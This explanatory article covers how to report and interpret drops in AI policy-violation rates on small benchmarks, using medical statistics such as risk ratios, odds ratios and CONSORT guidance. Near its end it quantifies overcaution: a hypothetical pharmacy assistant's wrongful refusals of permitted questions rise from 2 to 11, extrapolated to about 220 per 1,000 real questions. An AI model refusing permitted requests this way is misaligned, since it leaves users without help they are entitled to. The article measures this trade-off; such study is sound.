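# Reporting and interpreting reductions in AI policy-violation rates measured on small benchmarks

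## What is counted before and after refinement

Developers of AI systems write policies that set out what a system may and may not say in its responses. To measure how often a system breaks these rules, a developer gives it a set of test prompts, called a benchmark, and counts the responses that violate a policy. If the count is too high, the developer changes something and counts again. The drop between the two counts is the usual evidence that the change worked, and developers often publish it as a single percentage, such as "60% fewer violations". Many of these benchmarks have only a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, so the percentage can depend on just a handful of responses.

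A policy can be one sentence or a long manual. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2026) drew 15 fairness guidelines from the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. One guideline forbids any output that evaluates or classifies a person by sensitive attributes. OpenAI writes longer guides for conversations with users in distress. These guides, called taxonomies in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), describe both the behaviour OpenAI wants and the behaviour it does not.

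A test prompt is a message written or chosen to check whether the system follows the policy, and the response is what the system sends back. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators call a single attempt at a prompt a "trial". The term appears in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

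A judge then decides whether the response breaks the policy. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or a second language model with the policy in its instructions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses language models as judges. Its main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses in which the judge found nothing that the policy disallows.

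A flagged response is one that the judge marks as a violation. A violation is a response that a careful expert applying the policy would say breaks it. For example, a pharmacy's chat assistant may have a policy that forbids recommending a dose of a prescription medicine. If a user asks what the label on a packet means and the assistant repeats the printed dose, a hasty judge may flag the response although an expert would pass it. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, a language-model judge flagged 77% of 207 cases, while human annotators found violations in only 20% of them. *CompliBench* (2026) reports that judges also miss real violations.

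### Two kinds of refinement

"Refinement" means either response refinement, which repairs a single answer before the user sees it, or system refinement, which changes the system that writes the answers.

An early version of the response loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, where one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it in the light of the comment, up to four times. Parziale and colleagues split the work between three models and aimed it at a policy:

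1. A generator answers the user's prompt.
2. A judge reads the answer and the 15 guidelines, but not the prompt. It returns a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE, and for an UNSAFE answer it also lists the guidelines broken, the offending phrase and a reason.
3. If the verdict is UNSAFE, a refiner rewrites the answer. The refiner does get the prompt, together with the judge's comments and the earlier rejected versions.
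4. The judge reads the new version, and the loop repeats until the verdict is SAFE.

The refinement test ran eight combinations of models on 262 prompts, each of which had already drawn an UNSAFE verdict during the search for hard cases. All eight combinations reached 100% compliance, but the loop could end only on a SAFE verdict, so any run that finished would count as compliant. The number of rounds is more informative than the compliance rate. Most combinations averaged about two rounds, but a response in one of them needed 144.

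Other designs cap the number of attempts. In *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same assessor checks the original response and every rewrite, and if the last permitted rewrite is still flagged, the user gets a standard refusal. A count of flagged responses would then be very low, partly because some users got no answer.

A loop of this kind also fixes only the errors its judge detects. Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain on mathematical problems. They attributed this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT's feedback for 94% of instances was that everything looked good.

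System refinement changes the system rather than individual answers. The developer tests the system, studies the failures, changes the model, its instructions or its filters, and tests again. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a filter against leaks of confidential data through coding assistants, describes this procedure in unusual detail. The developer writes a first version of the policy file, runs it on a validation set, sorts the errors, edits the file and runs the set again. Editing stops once two rounds in a row bring an improvement of less than 1%. The developer then freezes the file and evaluates it once on prompts held back from the whole process. OpenAI describes a similar process for its own work (define the problem, measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model, measure again), but its five steps do not include a final test on held-back prompts.

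The second test is necessary because a change meant to reduce violations can increase them. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of language models that help security teams respond to incidents, adding the same policy text to the instructions slightly lowered GPT-5.2's violation rate but sharply raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### Forty prompts, tested twice

Suppose that the pharmacy's developer tests the assistant on 40 prompts, one trial each, and the judge flags 10 responses. The developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and runs the same 40 prompts again. This time the judge flags 4. Because the prompts are the same, each has a result before and a result after, and the 40 pairs fall into four cells:

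| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Not flagged before** | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| **Total** | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Seven prompts that had violated the policy were fixed, three still violated it, and one that had been fine became a violation. The table's totals, 10 violations before and 4 after, would be the same if the new instructions had fixed six prompts and harmed none, or fixed all ten and harmed four others. A paired comparison distinguishes these cases by following each prompt from before to after, but few headline figures include its details. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) does report them. On 186 tasks that asked a model to write configuration files for cloud services, automatically revised instructions raised the share of files passing every check, including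 a policy check, by 7.5 percentage points. With the revised instructions, 24 tasks changed from failing to passing and 10 changed from passing to failing.

The one prompt whose answer passed before refinement and violated policy afterward also shows that the example is system refinement. A response loop doesn't change unflagged answers, so the count of such prompts would stay at zero unless the judge gave a different verdict on identical text.

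All the usual summary figures come from the margins. Most of their names come from medicine, where researchers compare how often an event occurs in treated and untreated patients; here the event is a flag. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of clinical trials, defines the figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
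|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
| Residual rate | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |
| Absolute reduction | 25% − 10% | 15 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 15 ÷ 25 | 60% |
| Risk ratio | 10% ÷ 25% | 0.4 |
| Odds ratio | (4 ÷ 36) ÷ (10 ÷ 30) | one third |

Both rates count flagged responses, so they equal the violation rates only if the judge's mistakes cancel out. The relative reduction and the risk ratio carry the same information, since one is 1 minus the other. Odds, which are less familiar, divide the flagged responses by the unflagged ones instead of the total, so the odds of a flag are 10 to 30 before refinement and 4 to 36 after. Higgins and colleagues warn that readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect. In this example, the mistake would make a 60% reduction look like 67%.

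Every rate above uses all 40 prompts as its denominator. Choosing the denominator takes more care when a system runs several checks in a row. When Jouini let GPT-4o retry its failed files, the overall pass rate rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, but the number of files that failed the policy check also rose, from 9 to 14, because that check came last and more files now reached it.

The relative change also depends on whether one counts flagged or compliant responses. If the judge flagged 25% of responses before refinement and 10% after, it passed 75% before and 90% after. The developer could correctly report either a 60% fall in flagged responses or a 20% rise in compliant ones. The absolute change is 15 percentage points either way, and the odds ratio is one third for flagged responses and its reciprocal, three, for compliant ones.

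The imbalance reverses when the baseline rate is high. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on risky tasks and found violations in 286 of 300 human-reviewed runs. After the researchers added general rules to the agents' instructions, the figure fell to 122 of 300, which the paper reports as a 57% reduction. The number of compliant runs rose from 14 to 178, nearly thirteen times as many.

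The same problem arises in medical statistics, where it is sometimes unclear which of two outcomes, such as attendance and non-attendance, should count as the event (Plumb, Halligan and Mallett, 2020, *The choice and definition of summary measure for meta-analysis of clinical studies*). Higgins and colleagues advise choosing before the analysis and, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common outcome. For the pharmacy's assistant, that means counting flags, as developers mostly do already. OpenAI has reported one update both ways, as a fall in non-compliant responses in real traffic and a rise in compliance scores on its test sets.

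### What "60% fewer violations" can mean

A reader who meets that phrase may hear any of three claims in it.

The most modest claim is that the judge flagged fewer responses to these 40 prompts after refinement, 4 instead of 10. That is a direct count and needs no statistical argument. Because the judge's flags may be wrong, "flagged responses" describes the count more accurately than "violations".

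A stronger claim is that the system is now better on prompts like these, including ones the developer never wrote. For this claim, the 40 prompts are a sample from a larger set. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Only eight of the pharmacy's 40 prompts changed their result, so the developer has to address the possibility that the improvement was due to chance. If the developer read the same ten failures while rewriting the instructions, the prompts are also no longer a fair sample of their kind, which is why *PolicyGuard*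 uses a sealed test.

Most readers probably conclude that users will encounter fewer violations. Supporting that claim requires everything needed to support the claim about similar prompts, plus knowledge of what users actually ask. Evaluators use the term external validity for whether test results hold in the real world. Benchmarks often differ from real use on purpose. OpenAI built its test sets around cases that its models were not yet handling well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The pharmacy's 40 prompts might all be single questions in tidy English, while its customers write in several languages and return to a subject ten messages later. The new instructions could work very well on all questions like those in the test and still do little for those customers.

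### What to report

There are four main views on what the developer should publish after such a test. One is to report the relative reduction, 60%, because it shows how much of the original problem the refinement removed. Another is to report the counts and the absolute difference, 10 of 40 falling to 4 of 40, or 15 points, so that readers can see how few responses the result depends on. A third is to emphasize the violations that remain and report an upper limit on their rate. The strictest is to make no comparison until it is clear that the before and after figures measure the same thing.

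## The case for reporting a relative reduction

Rare violations are hard to measure in ordinary traffic. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the pharmacy assistant's responses to customers breaks the dosing policy. A random sample of 40 responses would then contain no violation about 99.6% of the time. Developers therefore test with prompts that are likely to cause violations. The 25% flagged rate is the rate on those prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often customers see violations. The 15-point fall doesn't carry over to customers either, because a rate of 0.01% cannot fall by 15 points.

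The relative reduction might carry over to ordinary use, though. If the new instructions prevent 60% of the violations that would otherwise occur on hard prompts, they could also prevent 60% on ordinary prompts, however rare violations are there. On this view, 60% is the only figure from the test that applies to customers, because the rates in "10 of 40 to 4 of 40" will never occur in use. OpenAI reported a relative reduction in 2025 when it claimed 65–80% fewer undesired responses.

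### The proportionality assumption

The view rests on one equation:

new deployment rate = risk ratio × old deployment rate

The pharmacy's risk ratio is 0.4. The table compares predictions for three possible deployment rates, assuming either that this ratio stays constant or that some other measure does.

| Old deployment rate | Same risk ratio (0.4) | Same odds ratio (one third) | Same absolute reduction (15 points) |
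|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.6% | impossible |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.34% | impossible |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.0033% | impossible |

The last row of the risk-ratio column means 40 violations per million responses instead of 100. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who applies a result from one group to another assumes that some measure of the effect stays the same, and that the prediction depends on which measure they pick.

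Doctors have long made this kind of prediction. A trial gives an average effect, but a particular patient may be at much higher or lower risk than the people in the trial, so doctors usually multiply the patient's risk by the trial's risk ratio. *Absolute or relative effects?* describes the tradition behind this procedure, in which statisticians who combine trials have treated absolute rates as highly variable and relative effects as fairly stable.

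Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give an example in which the procedure works very well. Without treatment, about 20% of patients with moderately high blood pressure had a stroke within five years, compared with 1.5% in a milder group. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups. The absolute reduction was 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Applying the 8-point reduction to the milder group would therefore predict a reduction more than five times as large as that group's entire risk.

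### How stable relative effects have been in medicine

Several researchers have compared these measures across large collections of trials. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) examined 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent from trial to trial than risk differences (the medical name for absolute reductions), and the two ratios were about equally consistent. In a second sample, of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad event gave their largest absolute benefits where the event was most common, as we would expect if the risk ratio were constant.

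Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, repeated the comparison on 64,929 meta-analyses. They used a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between trials is not due to chance. It was zero in about 44% of the meta-analyses with risk differences and in about 50% with either ratio. This result slightly favors the ratios, but Zhao and colleagues caution that the statistic is unreliable when trials are few or events are rare.

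These surveys therefore support a fairly weak claim, that ratios on average hold up better than differences when the baseline risk changes. They also cover smaller changes in baseline than a developer needs to extrapolate across. The two stroke groups differed in baseline risk by a factor of 13, while going from a 25% flagged rate on a hard test to a 0.01% violation rate in deployment is a factor of 2,500.

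Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, went further and called for researchers to stop using the risk ratio as a primary measure. They argued that it depends on how common the outcome is as well as on the strength of the effect. In their worked example, they held the odds ratio between heavy smoking and lung cancer at 2.42 and raised the share of people with cancer from 10% to 90%. The risk ratio necessarily fell, from 2.24 to 1.11, because a risk of 80% cannot double. They then looked at 140,620 trials and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

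Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) replied in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* that pooling trials of unrelated treatments could hide an association between the odds ratio and baseline risk. They examined 40,243 individual meta-analyses and found that the odds ratio did vary with baseline risk within them. In nearly half, the correlation was stronger than 0.5, whether positive or negative. Two problems weaken this evidence. Some of the meta-analyses had only three trials, and three trials fall in perfect increasing or decreasing order by chance a third of the time. The control group's results also enter both quantities, so a control group that happens to have many events produces both a high baseline risk and a low odds ratio.

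Xiao, Chu and colleagues made their stronger argument a year later, in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021). They called Doi's reasoning circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then finds that the odds ratio is constant. They concluded that neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio is stable everywhere. Doi's side defended its position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still cites the argument that a single risk ratio cannot hold across widely varying baselines because it is bounded.

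The 100% limit on rates hardly matters to a developer reporting a reduction. It rules out doubling a rate of 80%, but 0.4 times any rate is a possible rate. The gap between the two ratios' predictions matters more. It is small for the pharmacy, where a constant risk ratio means 60% fewer violations in deployment and a constant odds ratio means about 67% fewer. The gap is larger when the test is very hard. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, violations fell from 286 of 300 runs to 122 of 300. A deployment rate of 1% would fall to 0.43% if the risk ratio carried over, but to 0.03% if the odds ratio did. The 600 runs can't show which prediction is right.

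Colnet and colleagues defend the risk difference, the measure that the surveys favour least. They prove that it is easier to apply to a new population because it requires adjusting for fewer characteristics of the people there. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, this result holds only for some baseline rates, and they call the risk ratio a natural choice when a treatment prevents events.

### When a constant ratio would hold

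Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, observed that doctors assume a constant risk ratio on purely empirical grounds. Huitfeldt and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the assumption. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain. If susceptible strains are equally common in two towns, penicillin prevents the same share of cases in both, even if one town has ten times as much rheumatic fever. This reasoning requires that the treatment never causes the event and that whatever makes the treatment work is unrelated to baseline risk.

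A developer can ask the same questions about a refinement. For example, the new instructions may name the obvious case, a customer who asks outright how many tablets to take, and seven of the ten flagged prompts may have been of that kind. The 60% reduction would then hold in real use only if obvious cases make up a similar share of the violations there.

The requirement that refinement never causes a violation is stricter than it sounds. In the pharmacy's test, the new instructions fixed 7 of the 10 flagged prompts but broke 1 of the 30 that had been fine. If both proportions carried over, the equation would be:

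new rate = 0.3 × old rate + 1/30 × (1 − old rate)

At the test's baseline of 25%, this gives 10%, which matches the test result. At an old rate of 10%, it gives 6%, a reduction of 40% instead of 60%. At an old rate of 1%, it gives 3.6%, so the refinement would more than triple the violations. The break-even point is an old rate of about 4.5%. When violations are rare, nearly all responses already comply, so even a small chance of turning a compliant response into a violation can add more violations than the refinement removes, even if it fixes a large share of the existing ones.

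The 3.6% is not a reliable forecast, because it depends on one response that might have come out differently on a second try, and because new instructions may do less damage on ordinary questions than on hard ones. But the test can't rule it out either, and the problem isn't visible in the headline figure. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* uses the term "net" relative risk reduction for a treatment's benefit minus its harm. The pharmacy's 60% is a net figure in this sense, since it is the 70% repair rate less one new violation.

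Response refinement comes much closer to meeting the requirement because it changes only flagged answers. Its risk ratio is roughly the share of violations that remain after refinement. That share could plausibly be similar in testing and deployment if the judge detects violations equally well in both.

### One response can move the percentage a long way

A fall from 2 flags in 100 responses to 1 is a 50% reduction, and so is a fall from 40 to 20. If the judge had decided one response in the later measurement differently, the first reduction would have been 0% or 100%, and the second 47.5% or 52.5%.

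Each flagged response in the second count changes the relative reduction by 100 percentage points divided by the number of flags at baseline. With 4 flags at baseline, one response changes it by 25 points, and the only possible reductions are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. With the pharmacy's 10 flags, one response changes it by 10 points, so the 60% could easily have been 50% or 70%. The number of prompts doesn't affect this calculation, so a relative reduction from 4 baseline flags is just as fragile on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts as on one of 40.

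Small counts also tend to produce the largest percentage reductions. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* examined statistically significant findings from randomized trials of treatments for injuries. The average relative reduction was 73% in trials with 25 or fewer events and 16% in trials with 75 to 100 events. The likely reason is selection, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its effect looks large. Developers who try several refinements and announce the one with the best percentage would select in the same way, whether or not they run a significance test. A confidence interval for the ratio would show readers how uncertain an estimate from a small count is, which a percentage alone does not.

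### Fewer violations or more compliance

At the test's baseline, "60% fewer violations" and "20% more compliance" describe the same result. At other baselines they predict different results, so the choice between them affects more than tone. If compliance in deployment is already 99%, for example, multiplying it by 1.2 gives nearly 119%, which is impossible. Deeks compared four measures and found that the ratio for bad outcomes and the ratio for good outcomes differed most in how they predict benefit will change with baseline risk.

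In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed that medical researchers count bad events when an intervention reduces them, and count the people who avoid them when it increases them. Huitfeldt and colleagues defend her rule with the penicillin argument. The rule favours counting violations for the pharmacy, but it would favour counting compliance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *SOCpilot*, where added policy text raised the violation rate.

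OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) presents a reduction in bad outcomes as an increase in compliance, reporting that safe responses in long test conversations "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no baseline rates or counts. If the percentages are relative increases, the earlier system responded safely in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests, since a higher rate would exceed 100% after growing by half. It therefore failed at least a third of those tests, which OpenAI had designed to be challenging.

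The update may have reduced unsafe responses by the same proportion in both categories, even though a reader would conclude that it worked about three times as well for self-harm as for harm to others. Suppose safe responses rose from 50% to 75% in the self-harm cases and from 76% to 88% in the others. Those are increases of 50% and about 16%, but unsafe responses fell by half in both categories, from 50% to 25% and from 24% to 12%.

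The odds ratio avoids the asymmetry, but mistaking it for a risk ratio exaggerates the effect, most of all where violations are common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) warns that the exaggeration can be substantial once the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases, and violation rates on hard benchmarks are often well above that. For the agents whose violations fell from 286 to 122, the odds ratio is about 0.03. A reader who took it for a risk ratio would report 97% fewer violations, when the true figure is 57%.

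An overall odds ratio can also be weaker than the odds ratio in every subgroup, even when the comparison is unbiased. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which two equal halves of a population each have an odds ratio of 2.67, but the whole population has an odds ratio of 2.25. A developer who reported odds ratios by category of prompt could see the same discrepancy.

### When the percentage is informative

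A developer who reports a relative reduction needs to give the baseline rate with it, as Xiao and colleagues ask medical researchers to do whichever measure they use. The developer also needs at least 100 flagged responses before refinement, so that one response can't move the result by more than one percentage point. At the pharmacy's 25% flagged rate, that means 400 prompts.

A developer who wants readers to apply the percentage to real use also has to argue for proportionality. The developer can start by explaining how the refinement works and reporting how many responses it made worse on ordinary prompts. It is better still to check directly whether the ratio holds at different baselines, as it did in the two groups of stroke patients. Suppose the pharmacy's developer sorts the 40 prompts into 20 harder ones, where flags fell from 8 to 3, and 20 easier ones, where they fell from 2 to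 1. The risk ratios of 0.375 and 0.5 look fairly close, but with one more flag after the refinement, the easier prompts would have shown no reduction, and with one fewer, they would have shown a reduction of 100%.

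## The case for reporting counts and absolute differences

The main argument for publishing counts is that readers can calculate the other measures from them but can't recover the counts from a percentage alone. In that last example, a reader who knows that 2 flags fell to 1 can see that the reduction is fragile, because one more flag would bring it to zero. A reader who is told only that there were "50% fewer violations" can't check this.

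From 10 of 40 and 4 of 40, the pharmacy's readers can work out both rates, the absolute and relative reductions, the risk ratio and the odds ratio. In the other direction, "60% fewer" fits all three of these results:

| Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 60% | 0.3 points |
| 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 60% | 15 points |
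| 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 60% | 30 points |

The two totals still don't show how many prompts changed their result. Readers can fill in the whole four-cell table if they are also told one more number, that 7 of the 10 originally flagged prompts were no longer flagged under the new instructions.

Absolute differences also look steadier than percentages when flags are rare. One response changes the absolute difference by 100 points divided by the number of prompts, which is 2.5 points on 40 prompts and 0.1 points on 1,000. With 4 baseline flags in 1,000 prompts, one response changes the relative reduction by 25 points. The steadiness is partly an illusion, because the absolute difference can then fall by at most 0.4 points, and 0.1 points is a quarter of that. But reporting a drop from 4 flags to 1 as "75%" may lead readers to expect a great deal from the refinement, while "0.3 points"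 is unlikely to.

### Prompts per flag avoided

The pharmacy's 15-point reduction means 15 fewer flagged responses per 100. Doctors often divide 1 by the absolute reduction to get the number needed to treat, which is the average number of patients who must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. For the pharmacy, this is 1 ÷ 0.15, so the new instructions avoided one flag for every 6.7 prompts.

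Doctors calculate a number needed to harm in the same way. The new instructions fixed 7 of the 40 responses, or one per 5.7 prompts, and made one worse. The net gain was 6 in 40, which gives the figure of 6.7.

Counts and absolute differences are most useful when the developer pays for every response it checks. If a response loop cuts violations in deployment from 1% to 0.4%, the developer pays for about 167 checks per violation avoided. If the loop cuts them from 0.01% to 0.004%, the developer pays for about 16,700. The relative reduction is 60% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the loop is worth its cost.

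### What medical journals ask for

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reporting clinical trials, calls for both absolute and relative effects. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* covers the current version, in which item 26 asks researchers to report the number of participants analysed in each group, the result for each group, and the estimated effect with its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, the item also requires "presentation of both absolute and relative effect size". *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 checklist, uses softer wording, stating that presenting both "is recommended".

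The guidance illustrates the item with a trial that compared early with delayed treatment. Death or dependence on oxygen at the expected date of delivery occurred in 429 of 1,344 patients treated early and 514 of 1,346 patients whose treatment was delayed. The risk ratio was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), and the absolute reduction was 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9), or one bad outcome avoided for every 16 patients treated early. A reader could not have worked out that last figure from "16% lower risk" alone.

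CONSORT gives reasons for reporting both relative and absolute effects. Clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. But the absolute figure depends on the baseline risk, so it carries over less well to other populations, which is also the starting point of the proportionality argument. A small relative change in a common outcome can matter more for public health than a large one in a rare outcome.

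Few researchers follow the advice to report both relative and absolute effects. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of trial reports, found that only 8% gave both with confidence intervals, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews that put compliance between 8% and 20%. The first paper suggests that the rule may be too strict, since the event rate in each group plus either measure arguably gives the full picture without a second formal test. Under that looser rule, a developer could write "violations fell from 10 of 40 to 4 of 40, a 60% reduction". This seems right to me as a minimum, although the absolute difference of 15 percentage points is easy to add.

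### The contraceptive-pill scare

A British case shows what can happen when the public gets only the relative figure. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes how the Committee on Safety of Medicines warned in 1995 that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. The news frightened many women into stopping the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. In the underlying studies, about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pill had a thrombosis, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer one, so the 100% relative increase was an absolute increase of 1 in 7,000.

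Gigerenzer believed that the absolute figure would not have caused such panic. This can't be tested, but he also had evidence that even specialists misread relative figures. In a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third did not understand what a 25% reduction in breast-cancer deaths from screening meant. Most of that third thought it meant 250 fewer deaths per 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1 fewer.

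An absolute difference can also mislead, by making an effect look too small. An added risk of one in 7,000 means about 143 additional thromboses among a million women. A fall in violations from 0.01% to 0.004% is only 0.006 percentage points, but it prevents 6,000 violations in every 100 million responses. Readers therefore also need to know how many people or responses the change affects.

### A difference without a baseline

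An absolute difference published on its own can be as hard to interpret as a percentage. Google DeepMind reports content-safety results this way in its model cards, which summarize how it built and tested each model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists changes from Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't give either model's rate or the number of prompts. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) omit the same information.

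| Change from an earlier model, in percentage points | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.1 | +0.10 | +1.17 |
| Multilingual safety | +0.1 | +0.11 | −0.48 |
| Image-to-text safety | −2.3 | −0.33 | no change |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4 | −0.08 | +0.84 |

The August card reports changes more clearly than the two older cards. It marks them as "pp", for percentage points, and labels all four of these measures "Lower is better". The older cards use a plain percent sign, describe the scores as increases or decreases "in performance", and distinguish improvements from regressions by colour, so a reader could easily mistake +0.10% for a gain in safety.

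Even with the sign settled, the change of +0.10 percentage points is hard to interpret. It would be a doubling if Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate was 0.1%, but only a 1% relative increase if the rate was 10%. It could also mean one more violation in 1,000 responses or 100 more in 100,000, and whether a test can detect so small a change depends on how many responses it includes.

Readers can infer slightly more from a large fall, because a rate can't drop below zero. If the refusal score is a simple share of prompts, the 10.4-point fall that Google DeepMind reported between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash means the older model wrongly refused at least 10.4% of prompts. But the newer model might have eliminated wrongful refusals, or cut them by only a fifth, from 52% to 41.6%.

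Google DeepMind says alongside the figures that it expects variation in its automated safety results, so it reviews flagged content by hand. The review found that losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is useful information about severity, but without counts a reader can't tell whether the reviewers looked at ten responses or ten thousand. Google DeepMind also warns that it keeps improving its evaluations, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A reader who found a baseline rate in an old card therefore couldn't safely add up the changes since then. Google DeepMind makes the same statements for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

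Publishing the baseline rate with a caution like the one OpenAI published with its test results seems better than leaving the rate out. The argument for withholding rates is reasonable, because developers choose hard prompts and a journalist who saw "25% flagged" might report that a quarter of customers get forbidden advice.

### How often developers publish the counts

Like Google DeepMind, other major developers rarely report exact counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover the newest disclosures because the documents date from 2023 to May 2025. Judging by the 2026 Gemini model cards, though, little seems to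 have changed at Google.

A numerator and a denominator can still mislead if they count different things. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of the nine documents, reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so there were 1,640 responses. Users receive responses, and Kaur points out that the share of harmful responses can't be calculated from these prompt counts.

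The pharmacy example could cause the same confusion. Suppose the developer ran each of the 40 prompts five times and counted a prompt as flagged if any of its five responses was flagged. "10 of 40 prompts" could then mean anything from 10 to 50 flagged responses out of 200, or 5% to 25%. Kaur's proposed reporting template addresses this by requiring both the number of events, in the same unit as the sample size, and the number of responses per prompt.

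### Before and after the safeguards

Readers need the counts from both before and after the refinement to judge how much changed. Four flags in 40 might be down from 10 or from 30, or the assistant might have had 4 before the refinement too because the prompts were easy.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a related argument about dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone build a chemical weapon. It asks companies to publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards, which it calls mitigations. The earlier results help readers judge how much risk would arise if the safeguards failed, because they show what an attacker could obtain by getting around them, for example by retraining or stealing the model. The later results show whether the safeguards work. Those results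 are useful even if the model looks safe without safeguards because it knows too little to be dangerous, since they help show whether the same safeguards would be good enough for a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues' demonstration used four models that newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of chemistry knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test was a stand-in for testing the models without their safeguards, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to those versions. It also measured something different from compliance, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much the safeguards achieved.

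A developer measuring policy violations can make a cleaner comparison by running the same prompts with the safeguard off and then on. For a response loop, the "off" count also estimates what customers would see if the loop failed. The Gemini cards compare a new model with an older one, so a reader can't learn from them how much any safeguard contributes.

### Violations avoided and requests refused

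A system that refuses every request would be useless, but it would never break a policy on what it may say. On the pharmacy's 40 prompts, it would show a relative reduction of 100% and an absolute reduction of 25 points, and it would avoid one flag for every 4 prompts. All three figures are better than the real assistant's.

The developer therefore needs a second count, of refusals that the policy did not call for. The prompts for it should be permitted questions that resemble forbidden ones, such as what the dosing line on a label means. Kaur describes XSTest, a public test suite with 250 safe prompts that serve this purpose. Suppose the pharmacy's developer writes 40 such questions and tests them before and after changing the instructions:

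| Result | Before | After | Change in count | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses on the 40 original prompts | 10 | 4 | −6 | −15 points |
| Wrongful refusals on 40 permitted questions | 2 | 11 | +9 | +22.5 points |

The new instructions avoided 6 flags and added 9 wrongful refusals, or 1.5 wrongful refusals for each flag avoided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a flagged response is compared with a wrongful refusal. A customer who gets no answer can ask the pharmacist, but a wrong dose may harm the customer, so adding the two counts together would make little sense.

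The trade-off could be much worse in deployment, where permitted questions far outnumber dangerous ones. If 20 of every 1,000 customer questions were like the original prompts, the other 980 were like the permitted ones, and both rates carried over, the new instructions would prevent 3 violations and add about 220 wrongful refusals. Most real questions are easier than these 40, so 220 is probably far too high, but even a tenth of it would be 22 wrongful refusals to prevent 3 violations.

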